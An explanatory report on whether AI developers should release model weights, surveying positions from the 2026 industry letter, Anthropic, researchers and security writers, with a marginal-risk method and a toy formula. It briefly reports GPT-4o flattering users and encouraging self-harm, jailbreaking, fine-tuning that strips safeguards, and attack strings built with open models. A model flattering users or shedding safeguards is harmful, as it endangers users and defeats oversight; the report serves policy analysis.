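# Releasing AI Model Weights: The Factual Questions Behind the Disagreement

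## What it means to release model weights

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers over a large body of text or images until the model can predict, and then generate, similar material. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens the weights to billions or trillions of dials, whose final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Once a model is finished, its developer has to decide who may have the file containing the weights. The leading American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access to the models. Others, including several of the leading Chinese companies, post theirs online. Developers, governments and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether it is wise to release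 the weights of the most capable models.

People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. They type into an app, or their software sends requests to the developer's machines through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download as ordinary computer files. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gives the size of its model, which makes images from written descriptions, as a few gigabytes, about as much as a film. GLM-5.2, a text model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

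### What a person can do with the file

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so what they type doesn't have to be sent to anyone else. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives health care and finance as examples of where this matters. The holder can also keep the same version indefinitely, whereas a company that offers a model through an API can change it without notice. Researchers can examine the calculations that lead from a question to an answer. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its time. The holder can also train the model further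 and share copies of the original or the altered version.

The download is usually free, but running a large model is not. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised Nvidia processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. The smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. People without the hardware for a large model can pay a hosting company to run it, and the host can monitor requests, limit them and block customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. In practice, then, some control remains over who uses the biggest models and how, except for anyone who can buy the machines, or rent them and install the model there.

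"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though companies and politicians often use the two interchangeably. A fully open-source model comes with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the whole system, though standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process that must include. An open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's history unknown. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about adopting such models because "we might not know what's in there".

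Licences also vary. Some allow almost any use, while others forbid certain uses or restrict commercial ones. These terms may not achieve much. NTIA notes that use restrictions can be hard to enforce, and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, points out that courts have yet to settle whether copyright covers weights.

Developers have several options between keeping a model fully closed and letting anyone download its weights. They can give vetted users access to a capable model without handing over the weights (gated access), send the weights only to selected researchers, or release a series of increasingly large models and watch what happens after each step (staged release).

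### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model sees incoming requests. It can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse, filter out dangerous requests and answers, and ban accounts. If a fault turns up after launch, it can correct or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies that other people run. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer can ship filters alongside the weights, but that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off.

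Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model used in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues recorded more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone switch. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the weights, that determined attackers could retrain the models to do damage and that it would then be unable to add protections or take the models back. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models, but the independent researchers agree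 with it on this point.

Once people have copies of a model's weights, removing the file from the site that hosts it does little to stop them from sharing it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party can stop them. NTIA concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. This is the main reason the decision attracts more argument than other product launches, since a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later.

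Closed models are not perfectly secure. Users regularly find wordings that get round a model's refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking, and some services let customers retrain a model through the API in ways that weaken its protections. The developer of a closed model can respond when it notices, but the same countermeasures do not work reliably on weights that other people hold. Solaiman and colleagues note that central control also has a drawback for honest users, because the monitoring that catches criminals exposes companies' confidential data to the developer. Solaiman works for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open weights.

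### Safeguards, fine-tuning and distillation

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for its 2025 open-weight models, then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. Other safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, operate outside the weights. When weights are released, only the safeguards built into them are sure to be included. Stability AI packaged its image model with a filter that screened the model's output images, but told users in the same announcement that they could readily adjust the filter's settings.

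Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It takes far less computing power and skill than training from scratch, so a small firm can adapt a large model to a language or trade that its developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also give a model harmful skills or undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone posts an altered model, others can download it without knowing how to make it.

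Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which RedMonk describes as learning from the answers to millions of questions. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Google's open-weight Gemma models, for instance, derive from its closed Gemini. A competitor can also distill a closed model, usually in breach of the terms of service, because distillation requires only the model's answers and not its weights. Keeping weights private therefore does not fully prevent others from copying a model's capabilities. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling US models on a large scale. RedMonk, writing in September 2026, called these accusations unsubstantiated.

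### The dispute since 2019

Publishing weights was normal practice in AI research before it became controversial in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by present standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages, and the full weights that November. By then, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside partners had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI added two caveats that still apply to most evidence in this field: it could not be aware of all threats, and motivated actors could build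 such a model without its help.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, under a licence that made users responsible for using it lawfully and ethically. Meta was more cautious in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of text models. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023) offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a noncommercial licence, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Within days the full model was on BitTorrent. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Fortune, 2023) described how the leak revived the argument over open research. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive. In their letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they granted that open models help research and competition but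 objected that developers can update and control centralised models when abuse appears. The next month, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, openly to researchers and businesses. *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in a week.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the US government's first thorough treatment of the question in July 2024. President Biden had requested it in an October 2023 executive order, and NTIA drew on 332 public comments and meetings with outside experts. It considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to act, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA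 advised the government to collect evidence, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and keep the power to restrict "certain classes of model weights in the future". It judged releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and other technology already pose.

NTIA also identified a weakness in its own approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already available, so they might prove a serious danger only after a model that poses it has been released. The report's scope was also limited because the executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights, and NTIA recognised that smaller models were catching up with larger ones.

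Six months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under a licence that permits almost any use. DeepSeek (2025) rated R1's performance on par with o1, a leading closed model from OpenAI. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI ran its own tests in which it fine-tuned the larger model to cause harm, and it concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high risk.

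In the summer of 2026, open-weight models came close to the strongest closed ones. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. On 17 July another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to release them within ten days. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Late that month US officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models, and technology companies responded with an open letter opposing restrictions on open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about GPT-2 seven years earlier, but Z.ai's practice had been to publish its weights.

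In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, but the ranking shows that a restriction would now affect many working products.

### Four questions of fact

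Much of the disagreement comes down to four things that people can, at least in principle, find out.

- How much does a released model help attackers, beyond what they could do without it? If the help is negligible, the loss of control described above costs society little.
- How long do the safeguards inside a model survive once anyone can alter the weights? Those are the only protections that a developer can count on sending out with the file.
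- How soon do the same capabilities appear elsewhere? One developer's decision to withhold a model prevents harm only until another developer publishes its equal.
- Do defenders gain more than attackers from wide access? A release gives the same tool to people who repair software and people who break into it, so even a model that helps criminals could leave the public safer overall.

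## Who wants weights released, who wants limits, and why

Within about ten days in late July 2026, most of the large American AI companies put their position on open weights in writing. The technology companies' open letter against restricting open weights appeared on 24 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Anthropic, which had never released the weights of a Claude model, answered on 27 July with a call for mandatory testing. Two other positions come mainly from researchers and security specialists. Some want developers to withhold models above a certain level of danger, while others think such models will spread anyway and would rather prepare for that. Each group relies on particular answers to the four factual questions above, though few state them.

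### Release by default

Nvidia and Microsoft led the group behind the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its 25 original signatories also included Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike.

In the 1980s, the signatories write, open-source programmers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and runs in the US military and federal agencies. The signatories expect open weights to do something similar for AI. A hospital or a small manufacturer could build on an advanced model without training one, and would pay for the most expensive systems only when a problem needed them. Competition among suppliers at every level, from chips and cloud services to finished applications, would push prices down. Customers could keep control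 of their data, adapt a model to their own work and avoid depending on a single provider.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and altered versions are hard to trace. They give two reasons why governments should not ban open weights. First, attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Second, the signatories think secrecy is itself dangerous. Intruders can breach a closed model, or it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if an economy relies on a handful of such models, each one is a single point of failure. With open weights, many teams can look for faults and develop protections.

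The signatories make fairly modest requests of policymakers: computing power for startups and researchers, shared data and evaluation tools, no "premature restrictions" on open models, and no sweeping limits on distillation, which they regard as an ordinary technique that differs from unlawful copying. "Premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the signatories name no capability or event that would justify one, and they want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Since they also accept that nobody can take weights back, society would bear the first such harm before acting on it.

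Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out another weakness in the comparison with software. Programmers can donate their labour to an open-source project, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity that train a large model. If Chinese developers did distill American models, he observes, the closed companies have been paying much of the bill for the open ones. Artzi is a Cornell professor whose research depends on open models, and he also works for Google DeepMind.

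Some advocates go further than the signatories. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to approving an open release partly because stronger closed models already exist, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Under that rule, the best models would always stay behind paywalls, which the commentary likens to feudalism. Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, favours the law because he thinks it would slow the leading companies down.

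### Who signed, and what they sell

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter and its full list of signatories, shows more than 270 names as of 3 August. Microsoft has since closed the letter to new signatories. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were not on the list when the letter came out on a Friday, but they signed over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

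OpenAI's signature was in some tension with what it had been telling officials. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in the same article that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Signing also required little of the company, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

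Anthropic did not sign the letter. The final list also does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models had set off the argument, or Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models. However, Thinking Machines Lab joined an alliance that Nvidia launched the following Monday to promote open models as a means of defence. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot and instead appeals to American competitiveness.

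Money explains part of this pattern. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when people use more models, whoever made them. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits from having many customers, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that both were preparing to go public, and that a plentiful supply of open models could reduce their profit margins. Anthropic also has a particular grievance, because the White House has accused Moonshot of making Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web.

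These interests are a good reason to check each company's claims against independent evidence, but they only loosely predict the companies' positions. Google and OpenAI signed even though they depend on closed models. Anthropic's refusal to sign drew attacks from across the industry, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as at odds with developers, policymakers and partners just as it was preparing its share sale. A commercial motive also doesn't make a factual claim false. If Nvidia or a university claims that defenders gain from open models, researchers can test the claim in the same way.

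### Test first, then decide

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the company's reply. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither of his main fears.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government wouldn't need to publish anything, and he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, acting against their makers' intentions.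 He thinks open weights may well make these dangers worse, because developers can't step in after release. But terrorists and criminals are unlikely to operate through legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use wouldn't affect them.

Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants it to deter large-scale distillation, which he believes lets Chinese developers come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. He supports mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate in a limited way, since it has its own reasons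 to fear biological weapons.

Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses at least, strengthen competition. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. He wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone carry out an attack, but they are less suited to showing whether attackers or defenders gain more in the end, because that also depends on how fast hospitals, software companies and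 governments respond.

Critics doubt that this amounts to support for open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic would ban everything that makes such models good. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read among people who worry about AI, raises a narrower problem. Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he does not say what should happen then. This matters because a closed model might pass the same testing that an open model equally good at hacking fails. The closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts, while anyone can remove the open model's protections. Amodei hopes for technical progress and mentions research by Anthropic and a company called AE Studio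 on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched both off worldwide in response. The Next Web points out that Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models already offered the capability in question, which is close to what opponents of a ban on open weights argue. The article adds, however, that Anthropic was asking to keep selling access to a model it controlled, not to give the weights away.

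Testing before release has supporters beyond Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement could become formal once the tests had proved effective. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks an industry consensus is forming around outside testing. Gold reports that in September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

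### Withhold models above a danger threshold

No large company campaigns for outright limits on releasing weights. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten found that nobody had admitted to leading the opposition to open weights and that most AI safety organisations had quietly stayed neutral. The people who openly argue for withholding some models are mostly researchers, and the fullest early version of their case dates from 2023.

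In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to release, "at least initially". They accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm in software and in most AI. They were concerned about models that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks and could help someone cause extreme harm, such as building a biological weapon or disabling critical infrastructure.

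Seger and colleagues reject the comparison between advanced AI models and open-source software. Publishing code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because people find and repair flaws and users install the repairs. Flaws in these models take more time and money to investigate, and repairs are often complicated and hard to apply. Attackers have good reason not to install the repairs. They can remove the safeguards and study the weights for weaknesses they wouldn't otherwise have found. These weaknesses can also affect other companies' products. For example, researchers used two open models to devise strings of text that made closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic obey harmful requests.

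Seger and colleagues also ask whether society could get the benefits of openness in other ways. Developers could give researchers and auditors deeper access without handing over the weights, release models in stages, or let the public take part in decisions about them. Seger and colleagues admit that these substitutes have shortcomings. They want governments to enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licensing where the stakes are high enough, and they expect that some withheld models could become safe to release as society's defences improve.

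They also thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be capable of extreme harm. Developers have since published much stronger models than any that existed in 2023. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse had not followed, but warns against treating that as evidence of safety. Özcan and colleagues, of the Brussels research organisation Centre for Future Generations, are among the clearest current advocates of withholding weights. They would allow a developer to release an advanced model's weights openly only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Otherwise, they would have the developer withhold the weights or restrict who may have them.

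Their main complaint is that each developer now decides alone. One company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a comparable one with hardly any testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which OpenAI released after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target, and each release does raise the level of danger against which developers judge the next. AI Frontiers objects that a similar comparison holds open models back too much. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In high-stakes fields, only verified users with an approved purpose might eventually get the weights.

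At least one company that publishes weights accepts part of this argument. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that releasing weights indiscriminately "is not a safe path forward". Before publishing its Inkling models, the company checked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. For more powerful models, it would start with monitored access and vetted defenders, then choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It might publish a model only once defences had caught up. The company wants strong open models to exist, so it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate their dangers.

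People who accept that there should be a threshold can still put it in very different places. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it unusually high. It guesses that releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Its author still would not campaign against release, because open weights help independent researchers study how to keep AI under control. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, high enough that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. On this view, release would probably do more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*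 (danielms, 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves open models, argues that open weights are still far from that point and that governments should instead stop the development of the most advanced models.

An Astral Codex Ten essay also argues for waiting to oppose open weights, for political reasons. Governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so the essay predicts that a costly hack or a minor AI-assisted attack will bring restrictions before anything much worse happens. Fighting open weights early would use up influence and probably fail. The essay acknowledges that this argument depends on AI improving slowly enough for a small disaster to come first. Biological attacks are so rare that models might go from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone tried one.

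### Assume the capabilities will spread, and prepare

The security writer Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models had already become a serious threat by June 2026. Attackers could previously use a leading closed model by setting up fake accounts and jailbreaking it, but the provider kept a record that could reveal their methods and targets if someone later discovered the attack. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. Saxe considers it the first widely accepted open-weight model that can carry out long hacking tasks largely on its own. He expects that attackers can easily train it to accept any request and run it unobserved on eight specialised processors in a warehouse.

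Like the people who want models withheld, Saxe thinks open weights can give attackers something valuable, but he draws a different conclusion because this model is already out. In his view, government and industry have focused on keeping the best closed models from attackers and have kept them from defenders too, including Mythos, which Anthropic monitors for misuse around the clock. He wants corporate security teams and the companies that build their tools to have the strongest models, even if attackers sometimes got access too. The letter's signatories also want defenders to have capable AI, but Saxe's plan mostly involves closed models and would bring their developers more customers.

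In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a more general argument for preparing. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building in technical safeguards. Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she doubts that anyone can keep the necessary capabilities from them indefinitely.

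Toner argues that building the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, so governments can realistically keep track of the few organisations that do it. But once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching that level again falls quickly. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may need only a powerful gaming computer a couple of years later. A terrorist who wants help making smallpox needs only a model that is good enough for the task, even if better ones exist. To keep that ability from spreading, governments would have to monitor more and more people and machines, with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until officials had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight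 First Amendment Institute, adds that even nuclear controls, which could focus on enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner proposes instead using the delay to prepare. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies improve their security, build defensive software with the newest models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which models exist and who has them becomes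 harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urge governments to also reduce the harm that follows once a capability has spread.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work, because attackers might catch up too quickly or infrastructure companies might change too slowly. Her argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, a danger people have no comparable experience with. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of new capabilities, and welcomes the custom of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Her position is therefore close in practice to that of Seger and colleagues, who would withhold some models only until society was better prepared. They differ mainly over how much governments should rely on withholding models and how long governments can expect it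 to work.

### What each position assumes

None of these authors works through the four questions in order, so some entries below include assumptions that a recommendation depends on but its supporters don't state.

| Position | Added help to attackers | Safeguards inside the weights | Spread of capabilities | Attackers or defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Real, but not enough to justify restrictions yet | Altered versions are hard to trace; many outside teams will develop better protections | Restrictions would push development abroad | Defenders gain from wide access |
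| Test first, then decide | Possibly severe, especially in biology; tests should establish how much | Weak at present; research may improve them | Chip controls and action against distillation can slow it | Attackers may well gain more |
| Withhold above a threshold | Extreme for some sufficiently capable models | Anyone with modest skill can remove them | Slow enough for withholding to buy useful time | Attackers gain more from the most capable models |
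| Prepare for the spread | Serious; Saxe thinks it has already arrived in hacking | Too weak to rely on | Fast once a capability exists; delay is temporary | Defenders can keep up if they prepare early and get the best models |

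## How to find the factual questions that decide the matter

People in this debate disagree about many things that don't affect what they recommend. A question is a crux for someone if a different answer would change their conclusion. Readers can check this by supposing the facts turned out the other way and asking whether that person would still give the same advice about releasing a model. If they would, the question isn't a crux for them, however fiercely they argue about it.

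For example, the accusation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling an American model affects the decision to release weights mainly for people who think Chinese developers would fall well behind without distillation. If they are right, stopping distillation would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. People who expect those developers to catch up by other means do not need to settle whether the accusation is true.

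The same factual question can decide the matter for one person and not for another. Toner's case against relying on nonproliferation depends on the cost of a given capability falling quickly, so much of her argument would fail if the cost stayed high for decades. The LessWrong author expects some releases to cause many deaths but would still not campaign against them, so new evidence about biological weapons would have to point to far more deaths to change that author's mind. It is harder to tell what evidence would change the minds of the July letter's signatories, because they name no capability that would justify a restriction.

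### Counting only the risk a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used method for judging the harm from a release, which measures marginal risk in six steps adapted from computer security. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. The two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, but some of their 23 co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email tailored to one victim, can illustrate the six steps.

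1. Identify the threat: who would attack, with what resources, and how. Here it might be an unskilled fraudster who has a model write the emails.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters sent such emails long before open models existed, so the analyst needs to know how much harm they already did.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and the protections built into operating systems.
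4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks whether an open model helps fraudsters get past those defences more often than they could with a closed model or no model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with any new risk, perhaps by using the same models to build better filters.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. One assumption might be that fraudsters had previously found it expensive to write convincing emails.

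How dangerous a model seems can depend on what the analyst compares it with. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models can provide accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A researcher who tests only the model may conclude that it is dangerous, while one who also searches the web may conclude that it adds nothing, even though both have their facts right.

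The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion about a single model's risk. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned to cause harm did worse in biology and cybersecurity than o3, the company's closed model. But OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models. The comparison with open models is the relevant one for an attacker who can't get past the monitoring on a closed model.

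Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step. A 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, on whether open models would give people access to pandemic viruses, did not compare the models with information on the web or consider whether people could get the same help by jailbreaking or fine-tuning a closed model. Musser's study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. Seger and colleagues warned about malware without showing that open models had contributed to any attack.

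An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but on its own it can't show whether open models have made society less safe.

They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that find security flaws in software, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let people with no special skill depict a specific person, and there were already known victims. They made the cybersecurity judgment in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have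 improved a great deal since, so both assumptions need checking again.

Developers have been slow to produce the missing evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and proposes four standards for evaluating such models. One family met all four, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has a stake in the results of such comparisons.

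The six steps do not settle whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that their method provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and that it covers only threats people have already thought of.

### A simple model

A formula can combine the answers to the four factual questions about release. It also needs a baseline, which is how likely an attack was before the release.

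Added probability of a serious attack = b × (u − 1) × (1 − s) × (1 − d) × T

- b is the probability of such an attack in a year without the release.
- u is the uplift factor: how many times likelier the attack becomes when attackers have the model and nothing blocks them. A value of 1 means the model doesn't help.
- s is the share of this uplift that safeguards still block after release.
- d is the share of the added attacks that defenders prevent because they have wider access too.
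- T is the number of years until an equivalent model is out anyway.

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the baseline is 1% a year and the model makes an attack one and a half times as likely, which adds half a percentage point. Attackers can remove every safeguard, so s is 0. Defenders prevent a fifth of the added attacks, which leaves 0.4 percentage points a year. Another developer would release an equivalent model in six months, so this release accounts for half a year of extra risk, or 0.2 percentage points. The table changes one number at a time.

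| Invented case | Added probability |
|---|---|
| Starting case: b = 1%, u = 1.5, s = 0, d = 0.2, T = 0.5 | 0.2% |
| An equivalent model appears after one month | 0.03% |
| Safeguards still block 90% of the uplift | 0.02% |
| The model triples the probability of an attack | 0.8% |
| Defenders prevent more attacks than the release adds (d = 1.2) | −0.05% |

In the last row, the release lowers the risk. This can happen if defenders use the model to stop attacks that would otherwise have happened, for instance by fixing old software flaws.

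Because the formula multiplies its factors, one factor close to zero makes the others nearly irrelevant. If an equivalent model will be out next week, it hardly matters whether this one makes an attack twice or three times as likely. For the same reason, people can agree on most of the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two people agree that the model triples the probability of an attack, that safeguards block nothing, and that defenders prevent a fifth of the added attacks. One expects an equivalent model in a month and calculates an added risk of 0.13%. The other expects it in two years and calculates 3.2%, 24 times as much.

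People can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. One supporter of release may think that models barely help attackers, while another thinks they help defenders more than attackers. A trial showing that models help attackers a lot would undermine the first supporter's case but not the second's.

The formula can also help find cruxes. Suppose someone would accept an added risk of up to 0.1%. In the starting case, raising d from 0 to 0.4 lowers the added risk from 0.25% to 0.15%, which is still too high, so research on defence within that range wouldn't change the decision. Raising T from one month to a year increases the added risk from 0.03% to 0.4%, which crosses the person's limit, so the speed of diffusion is a crux for them. Someone who would accept 0.2% might have different cruxes.

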